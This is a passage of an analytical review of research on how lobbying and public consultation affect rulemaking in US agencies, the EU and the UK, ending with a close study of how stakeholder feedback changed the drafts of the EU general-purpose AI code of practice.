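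The measure is crude because it records only the direction of change. A company that wanted no rule and one that wanted a small adjustment both count as winners if the agency loosens its plan a little. The 126 people in the main analysis also shared only 19 outcomes, and 68 of the 91 matches came from people who wanted less regulation and got it. A few abandoned rules could account for many of those 68.

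Agencies abandoned seven of the 19 rules. For those seven, private contact was associated with a rise in the chance of getting the desired result from 43% to 84%, compared with a rise from 64% to 82% for the rules that agencies finished. Yackee treats this as suggestive because only 41 people had commented on the abandoned rules. If the pattern is real, private contact may help most when the aim is to stop a rule.

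An agency might abandon a plan because lobbyists have shown that it would not work. In *Influence by Intimidation*, Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese propose that an agency might also back down because a company's lobbying suggests it would fight the plan. Officials do not know in advance which opponents will sue or complain to Congress, and any company can threaten to for free. But paying lobbyists to work on an agency year after year is expensive, and a company that did not intend to fight would have less reason to do it. Steady lobbying therefore makes a threat credible, even if the company never states it.

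Suppose an agency values a new rule at 10 and expects a fight over it to cause a loss of 30. It should go ahead only if the chance of a fight is below one in three. If it thinks the chance is one in five, the expected loss is 6 and it proposes the rule. If months of lobbying raise its estimate to one in two, the expected loss is 15 and it drops the plan. This invented example shows how lobbying could stop a rule without teaching officials anything about the policy.

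The theory predicts that heavily lobbied agencies will propose fewer rules, which Acs and Coglianese call a chilling effect, and will withdraw proposals that active lobbyists oppose, which they call a retreating effect. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes their tests on 69 federal agencies from 2008 to 2014. When business lobbying of an agency rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, the agency issued 25% fewer proposals. Agencies were almost certain to withdraw a proposal if the businesses that opposed it had spent heavily on lobbying them beforehand. Older lobbying had less effect, which fits the theory because it is weaker evidence of a company's current willingness to fight.

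The study found that more lobbying was linked with fewer proposals. This can't be explained by companies lobbying hardest where an agency is busiest, as they presumably do, because that would tend to link more lobbying with more proposals. A hostile Congress might explain it by encouraging lobbyists and discouraging officials at the same time. The results also cannot separate intimidation from persuasion, because the same lobbyist can make both a good argument and an implied threat.

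Evidence from the SEC is similar. Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Rulemaking*, analysed 5,700 of the commission's notes on meetings with outsiders about 512 rulemakings. The more meetings a proposal attracted, the less likely the SEC was to adopt it and the more likely somebody was to challenge it in court. The researchers conclude that threats to sue seem credible when they come from people who lobby in person. But controversial proposals would attract more meetings, withdrawals and lawsuits even if the meetings had no effect.

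Studies that compare proposed and final rules cannot detect a chilling effect, because a rule that an agency never proposes leaves no draft to compare.

### Lobbying the White House reviewers

White House reviewers see a rule before the public does, and outsiders can ask to meet them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 final rules that went through this review between 2005 and mid-2011. Unusually, they could compare the text each agency sent to the White House with the text it later published. Their software ignored changes in punctuation, formatting and order. They first modelled which rules attracted lobbying, since lobbyists do not choose rules at random, and then how much the text changed.

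Rules changed more during review when interest groups lobbied the reviewers. They were also more likely to change when only businesses lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Haeder and Yackee argue that the reviewers, who are mostly generalists, use lobbying to judge how much trouble a rule may cause the president. If the lobbyists agree with each other, reviewers can please them at little political risk, but if the lobbyists disagree, any change will annoy somebody.

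Earlier studies had found weaker evidence that lobbying drove changes during the review, but they relied on the White House's record of whether a rule had changed, which counts a corrected comma as a change. The newer measure is better, but it shows only how much of the text changed, not in whose favour. *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, a campaign group, treats the finding as evidence that the office favours deregulation. In 2011 the group counted the people at these meetings and found that 65% represented regulated industries and 12% public interest groups.

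Haeder and Yackee studied the White House review of final rules, which takes place after comments close, so they did not measure pre-draft access. The same office also reviews proposals and might well respond to lobbyists in the same way at that stage. Their finding also supports Fan and Yao's suggestion that White House review accounts for some of the changes between proposed and final rules.

### Who agrees with the SEC's drafts?

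Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker studied more than 65,000 letters on 417 SEC rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. They sorted the letter writers into firms, sophisticated investors such as hedge funds, experts such as academics and lawyers, and retail investors, who are members of the public investing their own money.

Firms agreed with the SEC's draft 64% of the time, and retail investors agreed 39% of the time. Some of that gap arises because the groups wrote about different questions. The researchers therefore compared each group with the average writer on the same question:

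| | Firms | Retail investors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the draft | 7.9 points above average | 7.1 points below average |
| Agreement with the outcome, where the SEC adopted the provision | 1.2 points above | Slightly below |
| Agreement with the outcome, where the SEC dropped the provision | 8.8 points below | About 7 points above |

Experts and sophisticated investors agreed with the draft less than firms did but more than retail investors did. So firms had their clearest advantage before the public consultation, and little advantage on the provisions the SEC adopted. Retail investors' views matched what the SEC decided not to do. The researchers think objections often lead the SEC to drop a provision because rewriting it is legally riskier, which gives retail investors something like a veto.

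The evidence for a veto is weaker than it looks, because a group that objects to drafts more than others do will appear to be good at stopping provisions even if its letters have no effect. Suppose the SEC proposes that funds publish a certain figure, and 60% of firms but only 45% of retail investors support the idea. If the SEC then drops the requirement, 40% of firms and 55% of retail investors get what they wanted. Firms' 15-point lead in agreeing with the SEC has become a 15-point lead for retail investors. The actual figures for dropped provisions are close to this kind of mirror image of the figures for drafts.

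In another test, Downing and colleagues used support from all four groups together to predict whether the SEC would adopt or drop a proposal. Support from firms, experts and sophisticated investors helped predict adoption, but support from retail investors did not. The researchers interpret this as more evidence of a veto. But if the SEC can only adopt or drop a proposal, and retail support doesn't help predict adoption, then retail opposition should add little to a prediction that the proposal will be dropped.

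The fall in firms' advantage from 7.9 points to 1.2 also needs careful reading, because the first figure covers everything the SEC proposed and the second covers only what it adopted. Firms had supported the dropped provisions more than other commenters had, so they evidently lost some things they liked. That counts against the idea that the SEC simply delivers what firms want.

Firms may still gain after the draft in ways this method misses, such as by getting a provision weakened rather than removed. Du and colleagues studied specific changes to corporate governance rules and found that public companies' letters were more likely than others to be cited and to coincide with changes in the direction the companies wanted, especially when they asked for rules friendlier to management.

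When at least 80% of firms took one side of a question and at least 80% of retail investors took the other, the outcome was 4.4 points less likely to match retail investors' views. When experts and retail investors opposed each other, the outcome was less likely to match either group's views and more likely to match firms' views. The SEC cited experts far more often than their success would suggest.

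Firms that commented through an association were about 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the draft and 2.5 points more likely to agree with what the SEC adopted. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with the draft. The difference was even larger for retail investors who had meetings, but only about 1% of retail responses came with a meeting, compared with 15% of firms' responses. Guseva, Hutton and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, found the same division in 453 SEC rules, with retail investors sending most of the letters while institutions sent detailed ones and met officials.

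The SEC files many of its meeting notes with the comments on a published proposal, so some of these meetings probably came too late to affect the draft. If a firm visited the SEC to defend a proposal it already liked, the visit would strengthen the link between meetings and agreement even though the firm had not influenced anything. The few retail investors who got meetings may also have been unusual, for example because they led an organisation whose views officials already respected.

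### Influence, information or prior agreement

The studies consistently find that people with early access do better, and there are at least three possible reasons. They may change officials' minds or frighten them, they may supply facts that any competent agency would have acted on, or the officials may have agreed with them from the start. Downing and colleagues say their results do not prove that industry has captured the SEC, whose job includes helping companies raise money as well as protecting investors.

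The EPA's need for facts explains much of its contact with industry. Congress told the agency to base air-pollution limits for existing plants on what the cleanest 12% had already achieved, which required emissions and equipment data that the plants had. The EPA started more than a third of its informal correspondence with them. One official told Coglianese that, without industry's help, staff would be working from textbooks and writing "rules that are ridiculous". AI regulators face a similar problem, and the EU's AI Office held separate workshops for model providers while experts drafted its code.

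But companies choose which facts to supply. In a 1978 book on regulatory strategy that Wagner, Barnes and Peters cite, Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam advised companies to offer "carefully selected facts" and to bury damaging ones in irrelevant material. A factory owner could give the EPA accurate costs for three expensive filters and leave out a cheap one. The limit would then be too loose unless somebody else knew about the cheap filter. Public interest groups had fewer than one early contact per rule, so they were seldom there to point out such omissions.

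Some signs suggest that the EPA's rules leaned towards industry. Courts gave full judgments on six of the air-pollution rules, and environmental groups won five of those cases, partly because the agency had repeatedly declined to limit pollutants that most plants had no means of controlling. Those groups presumably chose their strongest cases, so the other 84 rules may have been better. Early access did not completely settle the content of the rules, since the EPA made an average of 13 significant changes to each proposal after comments, and 83% of the changes weakened it. The agency could have proposed strict rules expecting to retreat, but Wagner, Barnes and Peters doubt it, because a court examines each objection separately and gives no credit for compromise.

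The number of meetings is a poor predictor of a rule's content. An opinion article, The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, counted at least 111 meetings between regulators and Wall Street groups and 18 with groups that wanted reform, yet it welcomed the final rule as an improvement. That is one supporter's opinion, and the rule might still have been stricter without the meetings. Krawiec and Liu (2015), in *The Volcker Rule*, found that much of the lobbying concerned a single exemption, for banks that buy and sell securities to keep a market running for their customers. If industry won anything, it was probably in how that exemption was defined, which a general judgement of the rule could easily miss.

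Wagner, Barnes and Peters could not separate these explanations by finding out what EPA officials first intended, because companies were often in touch with the agency before a first draft existed. The advance notices Yackee studied come closest to showing this, since they are dated public statements of what an agency was considering, but officials may have talked to companies before writing them. People also chose whether to make private contact, and those who did may have expected a friendly hearing. No study has yet found a case in which access depended on something unrelated to the rule.

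## Do the American findings hold in the EU and the UK?

The American findings hold only in part. Studies of the EU consistently find that requests succeed more often when they come from a large coalition that provides a lot of information, but the studies differ on whether business gets its way more often than its opponents do. Most of them cover laws, which the European Parliament and the member-state governments can rewrite after the consultation, whereas the American studies followed regulations that an agency finalizes itself. In the UK, court cases show how a consultation can fail, but not how often consultations change policy.

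### The side that writes more

The European Commission often consults on a green or white paper setting out its early thinking before it formally proposes a law. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen* ("The Power of Information"), used these consultations to study 56 proposals from 2000 to 2008. She compared the early papers with submissions from 2,696 companies and associations, and then with the formal proposals. For the 42 proposals that became law by the end of 2010, she also looked at the final text.

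A program called Wordfish placed the documents for each proposal along a single line, according to how often they used particular words. Klüver counted a group as successful if the later text was closer to its position than the early paper had been. She treated all the groups on one side of the early paper as a coalition, even if they had never spoken to each other, and measured the information a coalition supplied by the number of words its members sent. Four charities that wrote 2,000 words each would therefore supply more information than a company that wrote 5,000 words and its one ally that wrote 1,000.

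When a coalition's share of the words rose from 25% to 50%, its members' chance of success rose by about 13 percentage points in the formal proposal and 10 points in the final law. The length of a group's own submission made no detectable difference, and companies did no better than campaign groups. Klüver (2013), in *Lobbying as a collective enterprise*, found that a coalition's economic power and citizen support also helped to explain success.

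The finding that coalitions matter fits the American evidence, but word counts are a rough measure of information. Every group on the same side of a proposal also wins or loses together, so there were only 56 outcomes for 2,696 groups. The method may also favour the larger side. Klüver placed the early paper using its own text, but placed the proposal and the law using summaries written by the European Parliament. If the program put an early paper too far to the left, most groups would appear to its right, and placing the next text more accurately would look like a move towards them. In one check against the allies and opponents that 347 groups named, the program had placed about 80% of the groups correctly.

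In nine of the 42 debates, the Commission changed its position after the consultation, and the final law then shifted in the opposite direction. Some groups therefore made gains in the consultation that they lost in the negotiations that followed.

### Does business lose?

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied what happens after the Commission publishes a proposal. They interviewed the Commission officials responsible for 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and used a scale from 0 to 100 to place each lobbying group's position, the final outcome, and the policy that would have applied without a new law.

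A group's score is the distance between its position and the no-law point, minus the distance between its position and the outcome. In a dispute over car tyre noise, manufacturers wanted no new limits, so their position and the no-law point were both at 0. Environmental groups were at 100, and the outcome was at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = +75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

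By this measure, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups gained and 44% lost. The average scores depended on how much the groups disagreed and on the Parliament's powers:

| Average score | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.8 | +25.2 |
| Groups strongly disagreed | −8.7 | +28.1 |
| Groups mostly agreed | +9.6 | +15.8 |
| Parliament shared the power to legislate | −2.6 | +30.8 |
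| Parliament had a limited role, usually only giving its opinion | +23.6 | +14.1 |

The last row is the closest to American rulemaking because no elected assembly could rewrite the text. In that row, business did at least as well as citizen groups. Dür and colleagues note that this matches what Yackee and Yackee found about American agencies.

The overall result depends heavily on the starting point. The medians were 0 for no law, 27 for the business position, 70 for the Commission's proposal and 50 for the outcome. Compared with no law, an outcome of 50 is 50 points closer to what a group at 100 wants, but only 4 points closer for a business at 27. Compared with the Commission's proposal, it is 20 points closer for the business and 20 points further away for the other group. These medians cover many issues and do not describe any particular law, but they suggest that laws often moved towards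 business after the Commission published its proposal.

American studies of comments usually start from the draft, while Dür and colleagues started from what would happen if no law passed, so the two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to. Dür and colleagues chose that starting point because they wanted to judge the whole legislative process, and on 27% of the issues the outcome was close to it. The draft is the better starting point for judging late-stage consultation, because a proposal that the Commission has published will probably become law in some form. Of the 125 proposals it introduced in 2008, only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn when the researchers checked.

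The scores measure alignment, and Dür and colleagues say that some groups may have been lucky. They relied on officials' memories, but these agreed closely with groups' written submissions for the 251 positions they checked. They mostly chose proposals that at least two of five newspapers had mentioned, and business may do better on obscure ones. They also missed any success business had in keeping proposals off the agenda. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen acknowledge this objection in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, reached the milder conclusion that business is no more influential than other interests.

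Adriana Bunea, a political scientist, reached a different result for environmental policy. She used written contributions to the Commission's consultations on five environmental laws to list what each group asked for and score how much of it the group obtained (*Determinants of EU Interest Groups' Policy Preference Attainment*). In *Evaluating pluralism* (2014), she reports that business organisations obtained significantly more of what they wanted than other groups did. The Commission was also more likely to grant requests for no regulation and requests near the middle of the range.

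Bunea studied the stage when the Commission was still drafting its proposals, which Dür and colleagues left out. Business could therefore do well during drafting and then have to defend a compromise in the Parliament. But Klüver also covered the drafting stage, across many more subjects, and found no advantage for companies. Bunea's five environmental laws may be too few to settle the matter. Bunea also recorded specific requests, while Klüver recorded only the general direction of a text.

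### When a company asks for a stricter rule

EU chemicals regulation offers a more direct comparison with American rulemaking, because regulators consult the public about particular substances and then decide whether to restrict them. *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* (Ambec and Coria, 2024) linked the comments to the decisions. Companies' support for regulation was strongly associated with a decision to regulate, but support from campaign groups or environmental agencies was not. National authorities' comments mattered more than anyone else's.

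Their explanation is that regulators allow for each commenter's bias. Suppose companies count the harm from a product at half its true size, and campaign groups count it at double. If the true harm is 100, a company counts it as 50. The company supports a ban if the product's benefits are worth 40 but opposes one if they are worth 60, although the product does more harm than good in both cases. A campaign group counts the harm as 200, so it supports a ban in both cases, and would even if the benefits were worth 150 and the product should stay on sale. A company's support for a ban is therefore good evidence that the ban is justified, while a campaign group's support is much weaker evidence.

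The bias can be large. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency compared companies' estimates of the benefits and costs of continuing to use certain hazardous substances with technical experts' estimates. The companies estimated that the benefits were 100 times the costs, while the experts estimated that they were 15 times the costs.

But other explanations would produce the same pattern. Companies may support a ban because they have already stopped using a substance, or because the ban would hurt a competitor. Regulators may also find a ban easier to adopt when nobody in the industry is likely to fight it. Ambec and Coria call their evidence on influence suggestive, though it fits the American finding that agencies follow commenters more readily when likely opponents agree.

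### Seats on the agencies' committees

The EU also has specialised agencies that advise on or write detailed rules for areas such as banking, medicines and food. Many of them hold consultations that anyone can answer and run advisory committees whose members they choose. Committee members often comment on drafts before the public sees them, which is a form of pre-draft access.

Arras and Beyers (2019), in *Access to European Union Agencies*, compared open consultations with committees at nine agencies. They listed everyone on the committees and everyone outside government who had answered an open consultation in 2013 or 2014, about 2,280 organisations and individuals. Non-business groups, such as consumer organisations and trade unions, made up 6% of participants in the open consultations and 21% of committee members. The regulated industries made up 54% of participants in the consultations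 and 42% of committee members. At the European Banking Authority, their share was 77% in the consultations and 37% on the committees.

Agencies seem to have used their choice of committee members to offset the imbalance among those who respond to open consultations. Legislators helped by specifying, in the laws that set up six of the nine agencies, which kinds of group should take part. But at the European Food Safety Authority, the regulated industries' share was higher on committees (49%) than in open consultations (24%). Overall, regulated businesses still held about twice as many committee seats as non-business groups.

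Insiders had an advantage whatever interests they represented. Belonging to one of the Commission's expert groups raised the estimated chance of a committee seat from 8% to 43%. An interest group new to Brussels may therefore find a closed committee harder to enter than an open consultation, even if the committee is better balanced.

Arras and Beyers measured who took part, not whether the agencies changed anything as a result. Their findings do not show that early access is fairer in the EU than in the United States. US law also requires balanced advisory committees, and the extreme imbalance at the EPA was in phone calls, letters and private meetings, which Arras and Beyers did not count.

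### British consultations that came too late

British courts have sometimes ruled a consultation unlawful because the decision had already been made. In *R (Sardar) v Watford Borough Council* (2006), the council had limited the number of taxis it licensed. It decided in principle to abolish the limit and only then consulted on the change, and taxi drivers sued. The judge accepted that a council may consult when it already has a preferred option, but not when it has adopted a policy and left only the timing and details open. The consultation was unlawful because the first Gunning principle requires a council to consult while its policy is still at a formative stage.

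In another case, the court objected to the government's choice of whom to consult. In 2020 the Department for Education temporarily loosened rules that protect children in care in England, because of the pandemic. Officials had discussed the changes with councils and care providers, but not with the Children's Commissioner, who represents children's interests, or with organisations that speak for children in care. The department had not planned a later round open to everyone, which an American agency would normally hold. The charity Article 39 sued, and that November the Court of Appeal ruled that leaving out the Commissioner and these organisations was unlawful, but by then most of the changes had expired.

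Neither case shows how often British consultations change policy. People sue over the consultations that went worst, and a court that finds a consultation unlawful does not decide what a good one would have changed. To estimate how often policy changes, a researcher would need a sample of ordinary consultations, with the draft, responses and final text for each. Departments usually publish their own summary of the responses but need not publish every response in full, so the researcher would often have to rely on the department's account of what people said. The American percentages should not be used as estimates for Britain.

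### What should make Europe different

If officials ask for evidence before they draft, they should have fewer reasons to change the draft later. Late-stage consultation would then change less text in Europe than in the United States, even if the public had just as much influence overall. Inviting comments early does not necessarily help outsiders, though, as the Volcker rule showed. Klüver found that in EU consultations held before the formal proposal, the side that wrote more did better.

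Weaker courts should make expensive legal comments less valuable, because the Commission can ignore any objection more safely than an American agency can. The Commission is also not bound by a logical outgrowth doctrine, so it can add obligations after a consultation as easily as it can delete them. This should help groups that want stricter rules. But requests for no regulation still did well in the environmental consultations that Bunea studied, so American agencies' preference for deletion probably has causes besides the law.

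Parliaments give people who failed to persuade the drafters a second chance to change a law, and the scores from Dür and colleagues suggest that citizen groups benefit most from it. The European and British Parliaments can both amend draft laws, but not most of the detailed rules that resemble American regulations. The European Parliament can block a delegated act but cannot amend it, and the British Parliament can reject most regulations but can seldom change their wording. Consultation may be the last chance to change the wording of these rules, so the American evidence is a better guide to them than studies of EU laws.

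The public record affects what researchers can find out as well as how officials behave. The EU publishes many comments. Pagliari and Young, in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, collected all the publicly available comments that interest groups had submitted online on a wide range of Commission initiatives. But the Commission does not normally answer each significant comment, so researchers cannot repeat the American studies that counted agencies' replies. Klüver had to exclude 722 of 3,418 submissions from companies and associations because they were very short or not in English. She also dropped six proposals because the Commission had published no early paper to compare them with.

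Klüver, Bunea, and Dür and colleagues studied laws, not the EU's delegated and implementing acts, so their work doesn't show how much these detailed rules change after the public has seen them. The Commission publishes most of the drafts, so researchers could compare them with the final versions, obligation by obligation, as Leahey did for American rules.

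## Did feedback change the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI?

Feedback changed the code a good deal, mostly in its details. The drafters recorded several changes that model providers had asked for, and most of these made the text less demanding. Outside evaluation stayed in the code, although many providers had wanted to keep it voluntary. Some of the biggest cuts came after the last comment round, and it is much harder to tell who wanted those.

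The code's longest chapter, on safety and security, covers only "models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The AI Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### Who wrote the code, and who could comment

The AI Office first held an open consultation, before anyone had written a draft. The consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The office then assembled a plenary of about 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They included companies, academics, campaign groups, officials from member states and foreign observers.

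Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the result, and gave them legal advice and organisational help. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

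The drafts came out quickly, on dates that Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records:

| Version | Published | Feedback due | Time to comment | Time until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days | 21 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas | 55 days |
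| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days | 102 days |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None | None |

The last column counts from the feedback deadline. The AI Act required the final text by 2 May, so the code was about ten weeks late.

Anybody could read the drafts, but only plenary participants and observers could send written feedback, using an online form. The form for the first draft, reproduced in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), asked respondents which working groups they belonged to and which sections they wanted to discuss. Participants could also attend working group meetings. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how Catelijne Muller, an expert at the Dutch AI policy organisation, presented at these meetings several times.

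The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers, at least one of them before the first draft. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists "responses from the provider workshop" among the material the chairs had drawn on. Providers could therefore speak to the chairs in person before the first draft, while most other participants had only the written consultation. The chairs met member-state representatives and members of the European Parliament as well. By March 2025 they were planning extra workshops for campaign groups and for companies that build products on other firms' models, but only one drafting round remained.

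### Six provisions in four versions

The first draft was thin, and the chairs said so. They left out most of the detail and printed open questions under many of the measures. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added much of the missing detail, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed some of it again. These six provisions show the pattern:

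| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | One of six listed systemic risks | One of five | Moved to a list of optional risks | Not among the four named risks |
| Performance indicators | Planned, not written | More than fifty | None | None |
| Outside evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Needed if the provider cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks expertise | Needed "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Needed, with exceptions such as for models "similarly safe" to compliant ones |
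| Publishing safety documents | Frameworks and reports, with redactions | Those, "or similar documents" | Relevant information, "where necessary" | Summaries, where necessary |
| Whistleblowers | "appropriate whistleblowing protections" | Main duties under EU law spelled out | No retaliation against workers who inform the authorities | No separate commitment |
| Copyright in other people's datasets | "reasonable copyright due diligence" | Seek assurances, or check samples | Seek information about how the data was collected | No measure |

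The list of systemic risks caused the most heated argument. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, replied that the list neglected documented harms in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, similarly warned in *EU AI Act* that work on the listed risks could divert resources from better-evidenced ones.

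The chairs kept discrimination in the second draft, which committed signatories to treating it as a systemic risk, and merged automated research into another category. In the third draft they moved discrimination to a second list, which companies had to consider but could decide did not apply. Giulia Torchio and Samuel Goodger of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, compared all four versions in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025). They wrongly say that the second draft had already made discrimination optional.

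A campaign group and a company, Hugging Face, had both asked for more attention to existing harms, but the revised list gave them less. In American rulemaking, agencies seem more willing to make a change when likely opponents agree on it. But Hugging Face was not speaking for the largest providers, so its agreement with the campaign group was not of that kind.

It isn't clear who wanted discrimination off the main list. A legal reason is plausible, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Campaign groups in the plenary objected in a joint letter published by CDT (2025). The letter cites a press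 report that EU legislators had also raised "great concern" about the code.

The final text partly reversed the earlier change. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the two-tier list, and note that companies must now work out whether other risks, such as those to mental health, are systemic. But the final code still requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only among examples of harms to consider, and Torchio and Goodger want a later version to list it properly.

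The performance indicators were numerical or documentary tests of whether a company was keeping its commitments. The second draft, for example, required that 80% of the evaluations a company relied on at the highest level of risk be state of the art and that half have been reproduced. The chairs deleted every indicator from the third draft and told participants not to expect them back. In several places they explained that an indicator was "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet it without achieving its purpose. One indicator required an average of two kinds of evidence from outside the model, which a company could presumably have provided with a quick literature search and a page of market statistics.

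This is a good reason, and the chairs may well have thought of it themselves. But dropping the indicators also suited the companies that would have had to meet them, and the explanation doesn't show whether the chairs acted on their own reasoning or on the companies' feedback.

Participants' positions are best documented for the provision on outside evaluation. In a note to the second draft, the chairs wrote that some participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft, while others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Providers said there were too few qualified assessors and feared that testing would become a system of official approval before release. The chairs limited the commitment to models that might add new risks or that the provider lacked the expertise to assess. They also let a provider rely on its own assessment if it had searched in good faith and found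 nobody suitable.

That compromise largely survived. The final code requires outside evaluation before release, but it exempts models similar to ones that already comply and makes allowance for companies that cannot find an evaluator. Providers won these exceptions but failed to prevent the requirement itself. The other side had probably asked for testing with few or no exceptions, and did not get it.

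Whistleblower protection first grew and then shrank. In the first draft, companies promised "appropriate" protection, and the chairs asked which parts of the EU's whistleblowing directive the code should highlight. After the first round of feedback, the chairs wrote that a variety of stakeholders wanted the code to restate the directive's main duties. They did this in the second draft, including the seven-day deadline for a company to acknowledge a report. The third draft replaced these duties with a short promise not to retaliate. The final code has no separate commitment on whistleblowing, although it mentions non-retaliation as one possible sign that a company has a healthy attitude to risk.

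The AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, so someone who reports a breach has legal protection whatever the code contains. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule may not be protected. The third draft of the code would have covered that engineer, because it protected anyone who gave the authorities information about systemic risks.

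The changes on copyright were mixed. Providers often train models on datasets that others collected. Under the first draft, a provider would carry out due diligence before signing a contract for such data. Under the second, it would try to check random samples if the supplier gave no adequate assurances. Under the third, it would only have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector's software had obeyed websites' instructions not to copy them. The final code dropped the measure. Torchio and Goodger conclude that the restrictions now apply essentially to data gathered by web crawling and so leave out other sources, such as content users post on a company's own platform.

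Rightsholders did gain something. The first draft only encouraged companies to appoint a contact person and accept complaints. From the second draft on, both were commitments, although the second draft did not require small companies to accept complaints. The Commission described the third draft's copyright section as a simpler and clearer version of the same core measures, but Torchio and Goodger describe it as a significant concession to model providers.

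### Can the drafters' explanations be trusted?

Unlike American agencies, the chairs had no duty to answer comments, but they printed short explanations of their changes in the second and third drafts. They rarely named anyone in these, usually referring to "stakeholders" or "respondents". In the governance part of the second draft, they identified providers as the source of a concern four times, and each time they moved the text at least part of the way towards the providers' position.

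This is the best available evidence that feedback influenced the code, since the people who made the changes are saying why they made them. It has the usual weakness of officials' testimony, and checking the explanations against the first draft turns up three that are misleading:

- The first draft required companies to send their safety reports to the AI Office before release. Providers worried that this implied official approval. The chairs wrote that they had "clarified" that the report was due at release and not before, but this was a change of substance.
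- Providers called the publication of these reports too burdensome. The chairs wrote that they had responded by allowing companies to remove sensitive commercial information. The first draft had already allowed that in almost the same words. The new concession was that a company could publish a system card, a shorter document that many developers already release with a model.
- The chairs described the reporting of near misses as an action they had "added" and encouraged. The first draft had already committed companies to reporting near misses, so the chairs had in fact turned a commitment into a suggestion.

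In two of these explanations, the chairs describe a loosening as a clarification or an addition, though they were working fast and probably did not mean to mislead. A researcher who relied on the explanations would count too few concessions. This is a reason to compare the texts themselves, as Leahey and others did with American rules.

The first of these changes is the strongest example of feedback influencing the code. Providers raised a specific objection, the drafters said they were responding to it, and the change lasted. Torchio and Goodger consider the change dangerous because the AI Office may learn about a model's new abilities only after the public can use the model.

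Not every change attributed to feedback favoured providers. The chairs wrote that all the groups had wanted to know what would make an outside assessor good enough. The chairs responded with criteria covering expertise, information security and independence. In Shapiro's study, American agencies also granted requests for clarification more often than any other kind.

### The dispute over access

In the April 2025 report *Coded for privileged access*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, and its German counterpart LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving industry privileged access through meetings with officials and the dedicated workshops. In June, Paul Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati, an AI policy researcher, argued that American companies were weakening the code.

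The Commission and the chairs did not hide the workshops, which the second and third drafts list alongside the surveys and working groups. The chairs wrote that they were trying to make the work "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible", and stressed their independence. So the disagreement is about whether the workshops were fair.

There is a decent case for them. Only a handful of companies make models with systemic risk, and they know things about training and testing that outsiders cannot easily find out. The EPA relied on factories for the same reason. The code is also voluntary, so it would achieve little if the companies found it unworkable and refused to sign.

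The case against the workshops is that providers could hear the chairs' thinking and respond directly, while most others had to comment on a finished draft within two to four weeks. A provider could tell the chairs that a test was impractical, and nobody with a different view would be there to ask for proof. The chairs could have reduced this problem by publishing detailed notes of the workshops or inviting a few independent specialists to each one.

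Participants' views of the process varied, even among those on the same side. BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the openness of the process, to which the European consumer organisation had contributed since September 2024. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of three of the working groups, complained that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Torchio and Goodger think the Commission mostly ran the process well, but they report that experts in the working groups noticed a marked loss of transparency in the final months, beginning around the time of the third draft.

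The companies did not act as if they had captured the process. Industry opposed strict measures on copyright and risk, and some firms repeatedly threatened not to sign. US government representatives also tried to influence the discussions. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went well beyond the AI Act. Most other large Western developers signed, although xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

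Complaints like these are weak evidence about how much companies influenced the code. A company that won some of the changes it wanted still has reason to complain about the rest, particularly while the text is open to revision. Meta's refusal to sign shows that it still found the final code too burdensome, but not how burdensome the code would have been without the workshops.

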